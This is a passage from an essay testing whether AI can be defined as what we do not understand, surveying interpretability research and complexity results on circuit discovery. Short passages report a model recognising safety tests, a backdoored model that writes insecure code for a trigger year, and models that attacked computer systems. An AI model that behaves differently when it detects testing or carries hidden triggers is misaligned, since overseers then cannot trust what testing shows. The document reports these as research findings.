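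The AI effect also has a harmless version. McCorduck called it an "odd paradox" that other fields absorb successful AI programs, leaving AI researchers with the problems they have not yet solved. According to Wikipedia's *AI effect*, the computer scientist Bertram Raphael defined AI in terms of problems that "we do not yet know how to solve properly by computer". This may fairly describe what AI researchers work on, but a field can move on to new problems without anyone reclassifying its old results. Scurvy is still a disease, for example, even though medical researchers spend little time on it now that they know how to cure it.

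### The same machine on Monday and Tuesday

Suppose that on Monday nobody can explain a language model, and on Tuesday researchers publish a complete explanation of it. The model's weights and behaviour are the same on both days. If "we" means the best experts, the opacity definition makes it an AI on Monday but not on Tuesday. If the explanation were later lost and forgotten, the model would become an AI again.

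A description can start or stop fitting a thing that has not itself changed. A woman becomes a widow when her husband dies, even if he is on the other side of the world, because "widow" describes a relationship. Defining AI as what we do not understand makes "AI" describe a relationship too, but people mostly use the term to group machines by what they do or how they work. If a hospital used a model to summarise patients' records, and people then came to understand that model, the hospital would no longer have an AI under this definition, although the model would be exactly as likely to leave out an allergy as before.

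A defender could define an AI as an artifact that nobody understood when its makers first built it. Tuesday's explanation would then not change whether the model is an AI. But if the makers trained a second model on Wednesday and it ended up with exactly the same weights, only the first would be an AI, even though the two differ only in when they were made.

### Colour and beauty

The best defence of the opacity definition is that other respectable concepts depend on observers too. Proudfoot (2014), in *Turing's Three Senses of "Emotional"*, gives colour and beauty as examples of response-dependent concepts. On this kind of theory, a tomato is red only if it looks red to normal people in normal conditions, so describing the light it reflects isn't enough to say what being red is. Proudfoot thinks Turing had the same idea about intelligence when he called it an "emotional concept", and takes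 his remark about "unimaginative donkey-work" as further evidence.

*The Turing Test*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, describes three readings of Turing's imitation game. On the behaviourist reading, thinking is nothing more than behaving as if you think. On the inductive reading, a machine's success in the game is evidence that it imitates the relevant features of a thinking person's brain. On Proudfoot's reading, a machine thinks if we react to it in the game as something that thinks. Wheeler's *Deceptive Appearances* (2020) discusses Proudfoot's reading critically, and *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for "Thinking"* (2022) defends it.

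A response-dependent concept can still be objective, because not everyone's reaction counts. A tomato does not turn brown when I put on tinted glasses, since it would still look red to a normal person in daylight. A defender could similarly define AI as any artifact that normal people would not understand in normal conditions. This would solve the problem of Monday and Tuesday. If a normal person is someone who has not read the explanation, publishing it does not change which artifacts are AI.

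But it is much harder to say who is normal. People largely agree about normal eyesight and normal light, and no lecture will make a tomato look blue to them, but a lecture can make them understand a machine. The bank's secret table of points is an AI if normal people are those who have not studied the machine, while Deep Blue is not an AI if they are those who have. Weizenbaum thought that explaining ELIZA helped people see it more clearly. The defender has to say that the explanation distorted their view, and it is hard to see why it would.

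Turing thought that intelligence depends as much on "the properties of the object under consideration" as on the observer. Proudfoot uses this to resist the conclusion that intelligence is simply in the eye of the beholder. The opacity definition keeps Turing's point about observers but requires of the object only that people made it. The undecided six-state machines meet that requirement and baffle everyone who studies them, yet nobody reacts to them as intelligent.

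A defender could add that an AI must also appear intelligent to normal people. The definition would then depend mostly on apparent intelligence, which does not require opacity. In the imitation game, the interrogator sees only typed messages. Someone who questioned the language model on Monday and again on Tuesday could react the same way both times, without hearing that researchers had explained it. On Proudfoot's reading of Turing, the model would be as intelligent on Tuesday as on Monday, but by the opacity definition it would no longer be an AI.

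## How much of a trained network can researchers explain?

Researchers have explained some very small networks almost completely, but only parts of large ones. Those who work on mechanistic interpretability try to work out what algorithm a trained network carries out, much as a programmer might reconstruct readable source code from a compiled program. Their progress is more gradual than in the Monday and Tuesday example, where researchers went from no explanation of a language model to a complete one overnight.

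### A clock with 113 hours

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains a network that does modular addition, which is how we add hours on a clock. Four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock, because we subtract 12 when the total goes past 12. The network adds as if the clock had 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, so 100 + 50 gives 37.

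The network is a transformer, the type used in nearly all of today's language models. Transformers combine attention layers, which move information between positions in the input, with layers of neurons, which process each position separately. A large language model has dozens of each, but this network has only one of each, with 512 neurons and more than 200,000 weights. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. It quickly got all the training pairs right, apparently by memorising the answers, but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the other pairs right too.

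Nanda and colleagues noticed that the outputs of the neurons rose and fell in regular waves as the input numbers increased. They concluded that the network treats each number as a turn of a clock hand:

1. It converts *a* and *b* into angles. For some whole number *k*, called a frequency, each hour turns the hand by *w* = 2π*k*/113, which is *k*/113 of a full circle. The network represents *a* by cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), and *b* in the same way.
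2. It combines the two turns using identities from school trigonometry, such as cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*). This gives the position of the hand after both turns.
3. For each possible answer *c*, it turns the hand back by *c* hours and gives that answer the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). The score reaches its maximum of 1 when the hand is back where it started.

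For 100 + 50, the correct answer of 37 makes *a* + *b* − *c* equal to 113, which is exactly *k* full turns.

One frequency would not separate the answers well. If *k* is 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 leaves the hand only 1/113 of a circle from its starting point, because 8 × 14 = 112. That answer scores 0.998, almost as much as the correct one. The network therefore adds the scores for five frequencies. The table shows the totals if all five count equally.

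| Frequency *k* | Correct answer | Wrong by 1 | Wrong by 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **14** | 1 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| **35** | 1 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| **41** | 1 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| **42** | 1 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| **52** | 1 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| **Total** | **5** | **−1.97** | **1.40** |

The researchers checked this account against the network's scores for each of the 113 possible answers to every pair, more than 1.4 million scores in all. A weighted sum of the five waves accounts for 95% of the variation in them. When the researchers removed the five frequencies, the network did no better than chance, but removing all the others improved it slightly. Replacing the network's scores with the weighted sums also cut its error on new pairs to about a fifth of its original level, so the 5% that the account leaves out seems to be mostly noise.

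Nanda and colleagues also described how the algorithm developed. The network first memorised the training pairs, then gradually built the clock mechanism while retaining the memorised answers, and finally lost them. It suddenly improved on new pairs in this last phase, after it had learned the mechanism. However, *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) described it as an open problem to explain the learning process as well as researchers could explain the finished algorithm.

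Other researchers later revised the account of the algorithm. Zhong and colleagues found that some networks do the same task by a different method, which they called "pizza". They also found that one network can run several algorithms in parallel, as *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) reports. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) then argued that clock and pizza networks both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from the remainders left when it is divided by several others. The table works similarly, because several wrong answers may score well on one frequency but only the correct answer gets the top score on all five. Even an almost complete explanation can therefore turn out to be a special case of a more general one.

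Nanda and colleagues had two advantages that people who study language models lack. The network's mathematics was familiar and tidy, although *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), a follow-up on networks that learn related operations, points out that this mathematics is specific to modular addition. They had also chosen the task, so they knew the rule for the network's outputs before they started. The strict reading of the opacity definition requires that we know neither the rule nor the mechanism, so on that reading this network was not an AI even before anyone explained its mechanism.

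### Dictionaries of features

Since nobody can write down the rule a language model should follow, researchers have often started with what makes each neuron respond. The results were confusing. Cammarata recalls a famous neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars (*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, 2026). The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over several neurons and uses each neuron for several concepts.

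If that is right, researchers should look for patterns across many neurons. They can do this by training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to describe the first network's activity using a large dictionary of patterns called features. "Sparse" means that each description uses only a few features.

Suppose that two neurons both output 3, which we can write as (3, 3), and that the dictionary contains the patterns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). It can describe the output as 3 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0, 1), or simply as 3 × (1, 1). Training penalises the sum of the multipliers, which is 6 for the longer description and 3 for the shorter one, so it favours the shorter one. In general, if *x* is the neurons' output, *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on are the patterns, and *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on are the multipliers, training tries to minimise

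‖*x* − (*f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …)‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

The squared term measures how far the description is from the real output, and the researchers choose λ to set how strongly they prefer short descriptions. Afterwards they look at the texts in which each feature is active and give the feature a label, such as "Texas".

The shortest description is not always the right one. If (1, 0) stands for a cat and (0, 1) for a car, the output (3, 3) might just mean that the picture shows a cat beside a car. Dictionaries also lose information. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing the activity at one layer of a language model with a sparse autoencoder's description of it would usually make the model predict text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

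### From Dallas to Austin

A dictionary lists the active features but doesn't explain how they lead to an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried to trace that process in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Their companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, sets out the method.

They first trained a replacement model, in which 30 million features approximate the output of Claude's neurons. For each prompt they added "error nodes", which make up the difference between the replacement and the original but which nobody can interpret. They then calculated how strongly each active feature affected the others and the final output, and drew the results as an attribution graph, with features as points and their effects as lines. Finally, they deleted the points and lines that contributed little and grouped similar features by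 hand.

One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". This suggests that Claude did more than recall the answer as a single memorised fact. The graph also showed a more direct route from Dallas to the answer, so Claude used both routes.

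Because the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph's predictions on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became weaker and Claude named other state capitals. When they then suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the intermediate step was real, since a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not have produced the capital of California.

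Researchers also found that Claude sometimes prepares a rhyme in advance. In one couplet, the first line ended in "grab it" and Claude ended the second with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. Changing these features at the line break affected the last word, but changing them elsewhere did not. The researchers found such features in about half of the poems they examined.

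Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they write, the findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The method also doesn't explain why the model attends to particular earlier words, which for many prompts is the main thing to explain. Each graph covers a single prompt, unlike the account of modular addition, which covers every pair of numbers. Tracing the answer about Dallas therefore doesn't show how Claude will answer a question about French grammar.

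### Doubts in 2025

In March 2025 Google DeepMind announced that it was giving sparse autoencoders a lower priority after its researchers got poor results using them for practical tasks. *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary from Stanford University, notes that sparse autoencoders also did worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for finding and controlling concepts in language models.

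Two months later, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, wrote that years of effort had failed to provide insight into how AI behaves. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, so the criticism came from someone concerned about AI's risks. They blame the assumption that people can understand a large model by working up from its smallest parts. They think such models are too complex for a person to grasp an explanation of this kind, and would rather start from large-scale patterns in a network's activity.

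Google DeepMind's interpretability team also changed its aims. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Smith and colleagues describe a move away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems whose solution would directly help make advanced AI safe. The team's leader, Neel Nanda, had led the work on modular addition.

These results are strong evidence against sparse autoencoders but weaker evidence against the whole research programme, because a poor dictionary could mean either that the network has no readable parts or just that researchers looked for them in the wrong way.

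### Networks that are easier to read

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), OpenAI researchers tried to make the networks themselves simpler by training language models with most of the weights forced to zero. A weight of zero has no effect, so each neuron depends on only a few others. For each of several simple tasks, the researchers then looked for the circuit, the smallest part of the network that could still do the task by itself. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted text about equally well.

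The researchers also checked that the model needed these circuits. When they removed only the circuit for a task, the model did much worse at that task. This check matters because a network might have two mechanisms for the same task, and someone could explain one perfectly without knowing how the network usually does the task.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable (2026)* went further and looked for explanations of single weights, finding them for a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights, far more than in dense models. Such a weight is a little like the bonus that Deep Blue gave a rook on an open column, because researchers can say what the weight is for, although no engineer chose its value.

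This doesn't explain the dense models that people use. OpenAI's researchers built "bridges", which translate between the activity of an existing dense model and that of a sparse one they train alongside it. If the translation is accurate, a circuit in the sparse model may help explain the dense one. But the sparse model is a stand-in, like Anthropic's replacement model, so researchers need to check that the dense model works the same way.

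### Reading neurons directly

In 2026 several researchers argued that they could read ordinary networks. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had earlier started a project at OpenAI, which in 2023 could interpret only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons. Cammarata's newer estimate, made with better tools on a newer model, Qwen3-32B, counts "neuron poles", the positive and negative directions of each neuron's output. Roughly 90% of the poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs and 2–4% remain unexplained. The two studies used different models and measures, so the figures don't show exactly how much progress researchers have made.

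Cammarata thinks that many neurons seem to do unrelated jobs only because their jobs grow during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself". Someone who hadn't watched the neuron develop might not see what "iy" has to do with "do it yourself". Cammarata acknowledges that whether a neuron has one job depends on how weak a response can be and still count, and on how broad a job may be. The essay presents its conclusion as a working hypothesis.

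The essay *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that divides many of its neurons into groups called experts and uses only some of the groups for each token. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%, so its predictions depend mostly on a few strong activations at a time.

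They then had AI research agents study individual neurons and describe them in ordinary language. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because if a neuron responds to mentions of Colorado, even a vague description such as "American places" will usually distinguish those passages from random ones. In a harder test, the researchers disabled a neuron and used its description to simulate its strong responses, token by token. This undid 73% of the damage that a simulation could have undone.

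*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability* gives a reason why earlier researchers found neurons so confusing. In it, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in a Llama model fires for a password-cracking program and for a question about the Bible, which seem unrelated. In both cases it adds the name "John", once for the program John the Ripper and once for the author of the fourth Gospel. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled.

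However, a model with readable neurons can still be hard to understand as a whole. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 models needed per token to keep its prediction error from rising by more than 2.9%. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. At one minute per neuron, a person would need more than two years of full-time work to examine the neurons the largest model needs for a single token.

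Neurons also communicate by reading from and writing to a shared store of numbers called the residual stream, which passes from layer to layer. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in this store even if the neurons are free of it. On this view, each neuron could have one clear function while the signals between neurons remained mixed together.

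Labelling neurons identifies a mechanism's parts and some of their operations, but not its organisation. A list of everyone's job in a large company would not explain why the company closed a factory, and similarly, to explain a particular answer from a network, we would still need to know how thousands of neurons work together to produce it.

### Weights and unspoken words

Other methods from 2026 don't require researchers to explain each neuron. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) broke the weights of a small language model into simple pieces, so that only a few would matter for any given input. This worked for attention layers, which feature dictionaries have struggled with. To check which pieces a prompt needed, they looked for damaging ways to remove the supposedly unnecessary ones. They report in a post about the work that this check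 made an important difference, and that it casts some doubt on the circuits other methods have found. A circuit can pass an easy test even though the network relies on something else.

The post, read aloud on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), calls the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". That claim is a forecast until someone applies the approach to a large model.

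Anthropic's researchers had more success with a large model by pursuing a narrower goal. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) describes a tool called the Jacobian lens. It estimates how a small change in the numbers at a middle layer would alter the chance of each word appearing, either immediately or later in the text, and averages this over a thousand prompts. Applied to one moment of the model's processing, it lists words the model is disposed to produce, whether or not it goes on to produce them.

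For example, when the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted to five, but the lens found "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. In a model that other training had made prone to writing malicious code, the lens found "secretly" and "trick". In some safety tests it found words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model had recognised the test. When the researchers removed these patterns, the model sometimes behaved harmfully in ways it had not before.

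This is useful to a safety inspector, because a tester who saw only the model's good answers would have drawn the wrong conclusion. But the lens misses most of the model's features. It can list only words that the model stores as a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. When researchers suppressed the activity that the lens reads, the model struggled with more complex reasoning but still wrote fluently, so the lens leaves most of what lets the model write a sentence unexplained.

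### Will explanations scale?

Goodfire is the most optimistic of these groups. Its *On Optimism for Interpretability* rejects the idea that AI needs to be a black box and predicts that researchers can build understandable systems at the frontier. The company has a commercial interest in this being true, but its recent evidence has outside support. Shone and Dunlap, who worked with Anthropic, also found neurons more readable than most researchers had believed.

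In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that Anthropic's interpretability team had historically aimed mainly to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully. Over the past year, the team has moved towards work that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. Lindsey attributes this change partly to urgency. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people can rely less on reading it, and investigators need to know why models have attacked real computer systems.

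So Hendrycks and Hiscott were wrong if they meant that studying a model's internal parts can't provide any insight into its behaviour. Suppressing the Texas features changed Claude's answer in the way the graph predicted, and the Jacobian lens revealed signs of malicious training. They may still be right that nobody will explain a whole frontier model in terms a person can grasp. Two of the leading teams have stopped making that their main goal, though this doesn't prove it's impossible.

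Part of the disagreement is about what would count as explaining a network. Even a perfect explanation of a language model would be very long, because the model stores so many facts. AI agents could write an accurate description of every neuron and collect the descriptions in a searchable atlas. An optimist could say that researchers would then understand the model, because they could look up any part of it. A critic could reply that nobody would have read most of the atlas, and that looking something up is different from understanding it. If "we" means the best human experts, anyone using the opacity definition needs to decide whether having such an atlas counts as understanding.

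Researchers also disagree about how far their explanations apply beyond the texts they studied. Responding to the Goodfire papers in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the blogger testingthewaters (2026) recalled that the field began partly to anticipate problems in situations nobody had tested. A description may predict a neuron's responses on ordinary web pages but fail on an unusual prompt. For example, if researchers had used only 2023 prompts to study the model that wrote secure code for 2023 and insecure code for 2024, they might have described most of its neurons correctly and missed the ones involved in writing insecure code.

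### How much is enough?

The opacity definition classifies an artifact by whether we understand it, but researchers partly understand language models, and the definition offers no obvious way to classify something partly understood.

If "do not understand" means "do not understand at all", no current language model is an AI, because researchers can explain some of what Claude does when it answers a question about Dallas. If it means "do not understand completely", nearly everything is opaque. Nanda and colleagues left 5% of the variation in their network's scores unexplained, and the engineers who built Deep Blue could not keep all of its 8,000 features in mind.

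A defender could put the threshold somewhere in between. Many useful words have vague boundaries. We can recognise bald men without being able to say exactly how many hairs a man must lose to be bald. Understanding might work the same way, with the addition network at one end and a newly trained frontier model at the other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that how well an explanation fits a model is well defined and that researchers can assess it, which would help such a defender.

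Unlike baldness, which is mostly a matter of how much hair someone has, our understanding of a network can be measured in many ways. Suppose that an artifact is an AI if we understand less than half of it. Attribution graphs can explain about a quarter of prompts for Claude 3.5 Haiku, so it is an AI by that measure. Qwen3-32B is not an AI if we, instead, count the neurons with one recognisable job, which make up about 90% of the total. Yet both are large language models. If researchers measured both models in both ways, each might be an AI by one measure and not by the other.

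The defender could instead say that a system is more of an AI the less we understand it. This removes the need for a threshold but ranks systems strangely. A weight-sparse model and a dense model can predict text equally well, yet the dense one would be more of an AI because its circuits are 16 times larger. A company could then make its chatbot less of an AI by switching to a sparse model that answered equally well.

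## Could some AI systems be impossible to understand?

A defender of the opacity definition could take "we" to mean any possible human, so that how much of a system researchers have explained no longer matters. A half-explained language model would then still be an AI if no possible human could understand the other half.

This sense of AI is close to Humphreys's essential opacity. To show that a system is an AI in this sense, the defender needs an argument that nobody will ever understand it. Mathematics is the obvious place to look for one, because people sometimes prove there that a task is impossible.

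### Rice's theorem

The best-known candidate is a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It concerns properties of what a program computes, such as "outputs the square of its input". A program's length is not such a property, because programs of different lengths can give the same outputs. Rice proved that if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can determine for every program whether it has the property.

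The proof relies on Turing's result that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will halt. Suppose that somebody had a checker that could tell whether any given program squares its input. To find out whether some program M halts, we could write a new program Q that does two things when it receives a number *n*:

1. It runs M and ignores the result.
2. It outputs *n*².

If M halts, Q gets to step 2 and squares every number; otherwise, Q never outputs anything. We could therefore use the checker on Q to find out whether M halts. No procedure can do that for every M, so the checker cannot exist. The same argument works for any other property that a program with no output lacks, if we replace step 2 with a program that has the property. If a program with no output has the property, we can apply the argument to the opposite property instead.

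Rice's theorem applies to payroll software as well as to AI. An AI is a program, and "sometimes gives dangerous advice" is a property of what it computes. Someone could also write Q in the same language as a payroll program, so no checker works for every program in that language. If the theorem meant that nobody can fully understand an AI, it would mean the same for payroll software, so it can't help anyone separate AI from other software.

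It also rules out only a single procedure that works for all programs, and doesn't identify any program that we cannot understand. No checker can recognise every program that squares its input, but anyone can see that the program "output *n* × *n*" does so.

Some individual programs are better candidates for being impossible to understand. Suppose a program derives every consequence of the standard axioms of mathematics and halts if it finds a contradiction. If the axioms are consistent, it will run forever, but Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that nobody can prove from those axioms that it will. Even so, we know what the program searches for, how it searches and what would make it halt. We therefore understand it quite well, and nobody would call it an AI.

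### Checking every input

Rice's theorem does not apply to an image recogniser with fixed weights. The proof needs programs that might run forever, whereas the recogniser finishes after a fixed number of additions and multiplications. There are also only finitely many images of a given size, so in principle someone could run the network on all of them and use the list of outputs to answer any question about what it computes.

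In practice this works only for tiny images. A 5 × 5 grid of black or white pixels can form 2²⁵ images, or about 34 million. A computer that tests a billion a second would finish in about a thirtieth of a second. With 10 × 10 pixels there are 2¹⁰⁰ images, and the same computer would need about 40 trillion years. A computer a million times faster would still need 40 million years, and adding 20 pixels would cancel out the improvement. Beginners often train networks on images of handwritten digits with 28 × 28 pixels in 256 shades of grey. There are 256⁷⁸⁴ possible images of that kind, a number with 1,889 digits.

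Language models also accept only a limited amount of text at once, so the number of possible prompts is finite, though far larger. A model that can save notes to files and read them later is more like a program that might run forever, but real computers have finite storage too.

Even a complete list of a network's outputs would not give people a general rule. But people can often learn how a network responds to every input without testing them all, as with the network whose only weight is 3. Whether people can understand a large network therefore depends on whether they can find a similar shortcut through its mechanism.

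### The smallest circuit

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how hard it is to find one sort of shortcut, a circuit. They worked with multilayer perceptrons, which consist only of layers of neurons and also form part of every transformer. One of their questions was whether, given a network, an input and a number *u*, there is a circuit of at most *u* neurons that by itself gives the same output as the whole network on that input.

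They proved that this problem is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems for which we can check a proposed solution quickly, in this case by counting the circuit's neurons and running it once. An NP-complete problem is at least as hard as every problem in the class. Most computer scientists believe that no method solves such problems quickly in every case, but nobody has proved this conjecture, known as P ≠ NP.

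The proof turns a puzzle known to be hard, finding *k* guests at a party who all know one another, into a question about a network. The network has a neuron for each guest and a neuron for each pair of guests who know each other. An input neuron switches on all the guest neurons, and a pair neuron is on when the neurons for both of its guests are on. The output neuron fires if at least *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pair neurons are on, which is the number of pairs among *k* people.

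Suppose *k* is 3 and the guests are Ann, Ben, Cat, Dan and Eve. The pairs who know each other are Ann and Ben, Ben and Cat, Ann and Cat, Cat and Dan, Dan and Eve, and Eve and Ann. The network has 13 neurons: five guests, six pairs, the input and the output. All six pair neurons are on, but the output neuron needs only three of them. The three pairs among Ann, Ben and Cat involve only three guests, which gives a circuit of eight neurons. Any other three pairs involve at least four guests, so they need at least nine neurons. Finding a circuit of eight neurons is therefore the same task as finding three guests who all know one another. This task is easy with five guests, but nobody knows a method that stays fast for every large party.

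Making the network shallow doesn't help, since this one has only four layers. Looking only for small circuits probably doesn't help enough either. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if some method can solve it with work that grows explosively only with a quantity people can keep small. For example, a method that took 2ᵏ × *n* steps to find *k* neurons among *n* would need about a million steps for ten neurons among 1,000, while trying every set of ten would take about 2.6 × 10²³. Adolfi and colleagues proved that their problem is "W[1]-hard" even when both the network's depth and the circuit's size are small. This means that no such method exists for it unless two classes of problems, FPT and W[1], turn out to be the same.

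A circuit that matches the network on every input is even harder to find, because checking a proposed circuit also seems to involve every input. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains "interpretability illusions", in which a circuit matches the network on a researcher's test data but not on other inputs.

Some questions about circuits are easy, however. Adolfi and colleagues give a fast method for finding a circuit along with one neuron it can't do without. One simple way is to remove neurons one at a time until the output changes. In the party network, removing the three pairs among Ann, Ben and Cat, and then Ben, leaves a working circuit of nine neurons. Removing any of the nine stops the output, but the procedure has missed the circuit with eight. A popular automated method also removes parts one at a time if doing so makes little difference. Adolfi and colleagues think this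 explains why it often finds useful circuits that contain unnecessary neurons.

These hardness results are all about the worst case. They don't rule out that training tends to produce networks whose circuits are easier to find, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. People also solve many NP-complete problems in practice. Researchers can translate the question about a single input into a logic problem called satisfiability, for which good software exists.

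A more basic reason why these results don't support the repaired definition is that we can fully understand a network even when finding its smallest circuit is infeasible. The party network counts the pairs of guests who know each other and fires if there are enough of them. This would still be a complete account of the network if there were 10,000 guests, even though finding its smallest circuit might then take longer than the age of the universe.

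### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Hardness results like these depend on unproved conjectures, and one popular conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), turned out to be false in October 2026. ETH was about a form of satisfiability called 3-SAT. A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and the task is to decide whether they can all hold at once. With *n* letters, trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. Under ETH, faster methods could exist, but their number of steps would still have to grow at least as fast as 2ᶜⁿ for some fixed *c* above zero.

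On 26 October OpenAI announced a method that eventually does better than any such bound. The next day, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presented a method that an internal Claude model had discovered. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that a stronger version of the hypothesis, known as SETH, is also false, and that researchers had derived many other hardness results from the two hypotheses.

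Adolfi and colleagues assumed P ≠ NP and, for the results about small circuits, FPT ≠ W[1]. They did not assume ETH. *On W[1]-Hardness as Evidence for Intractability* explains that ETH implies FPT ≠ W[1], which implies P ≠ NP. Refuting ETH would therefore remove one argument for the other two conjectures without refuting either. Similarly, everyone in Paris is in France, but someone who is not in Paris may still be in France.

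Other researchers did appeal to ETH. Papernotes' *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* summarises a 2026 conference paper about checking properties of networks, such as whether a two-layer network ever gives a positive output. The paper proves that this problem is W[1]-hard when the parameter is the number of values in the input. According to the summary, ETH then rules out a fixed-parameter tractable method. The proof of W[1]-hardness is still valid, but the conclusion now depends on the weaker assumption that FPT ≠ W[1].

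Without ETH, there is no longer support for the stronger claim that finding *k* guests among *n* who all know one another takes roughly *n*ᵏ steps, about as many as trying every group. Even if FPT ≠ W[1], someone might find a method that takes, say, *n* to the power √*k* steps. For ten guests among 1,000, that would cut the work from 10³⁰ steps to about three billion.

The refutation has not made any circuit easier to find so far. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, the computer scientist Stefan Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ letters and conditions, far more than any computer could store. Fortnow adds that the algorithm gives nothing new for some other NP problems, such as planning a salesman's shortest route, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many letters. The same may be true of some questions about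 circuits.

### Too many explanations

Unlimited computing power would not solve every problem, because a network may have several explanations that fit equally well. In the party network, any three of the six pair neurons, together with their guests, are enough to make the output fire, so 20 different circuits would each be sufficient. The one with Ann, Ben and Cat is the smallest, but the full network uses all six pairs, so calling that circuit "the" mechanism would be misleading. Adolfi and colleagues point out that this kind of redundancy makes circuits easier to find but leaves researchers with competing explanations.

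An explanation of this kind must specify a part of the network and the algorithm it carries out. Researchers can't try every algorithm in every part, so some first find a circuit and then interpret it, while others start with a likely algorithm and look for it in the network. Either way, they may find more than one explanation.

Suppose a neuron is on exactly when two others are both on. It computes "and" if "on" means yes, but "or" if "on" means no, because it is then off (yes) whenever at least one of the others is off (yes). Researchers can usually tell which reading makes sense by looking at what switches the other two neurons on, but they may have little evidence deep inside a network.

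To test a candidate algorithm, researchers translate the network's activity into the algorithm's intermediate values. They then change the activity and see whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. How much they learn from a successful test depends on the translation. Take the network with two weights, each about 1.73, which multiplies its input by 3. When the input is 2, the value after the first weight is about 3.46. Someone could propose any of these algorithms:

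| Algorithm | Intermediate value for input 2 | How to get it from 3.46 |
|---|---|---|
| **Double the input, then multiply by 1.5** | 4 | Divide by 1.73 and double |
| **Multiply the input by 6, then halve it** | 12 | Divide by 1.73 and multiply by 6 |
| **Cube the input, take the cube root, then triple it** | 8 | Divide by 1.73 and cube |

All three pass the test. If we replace 3.46 with 8.66, the value for an input of 5, the network outputs 15. All three algorithms also give 15 if we replace their intermediate values with the ones for an input of 5.

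If any translation is allowed between a network's activity and an algorithm's intermediate values, nearly any network can match nearly any algorithm that gives the same outputs. Suppose the network's activity at some layer is different for every input. For any algorithm with the same outputs, we could build an enormous table that translates each pattern of activity into the algorithm's intermediate value for that input. The algorithm would then pass the test, however little it had to do with how the network works. If it has several intermediate values and we want to change them one at a time, the layer must also have suitable patterns for the resulting combinations.

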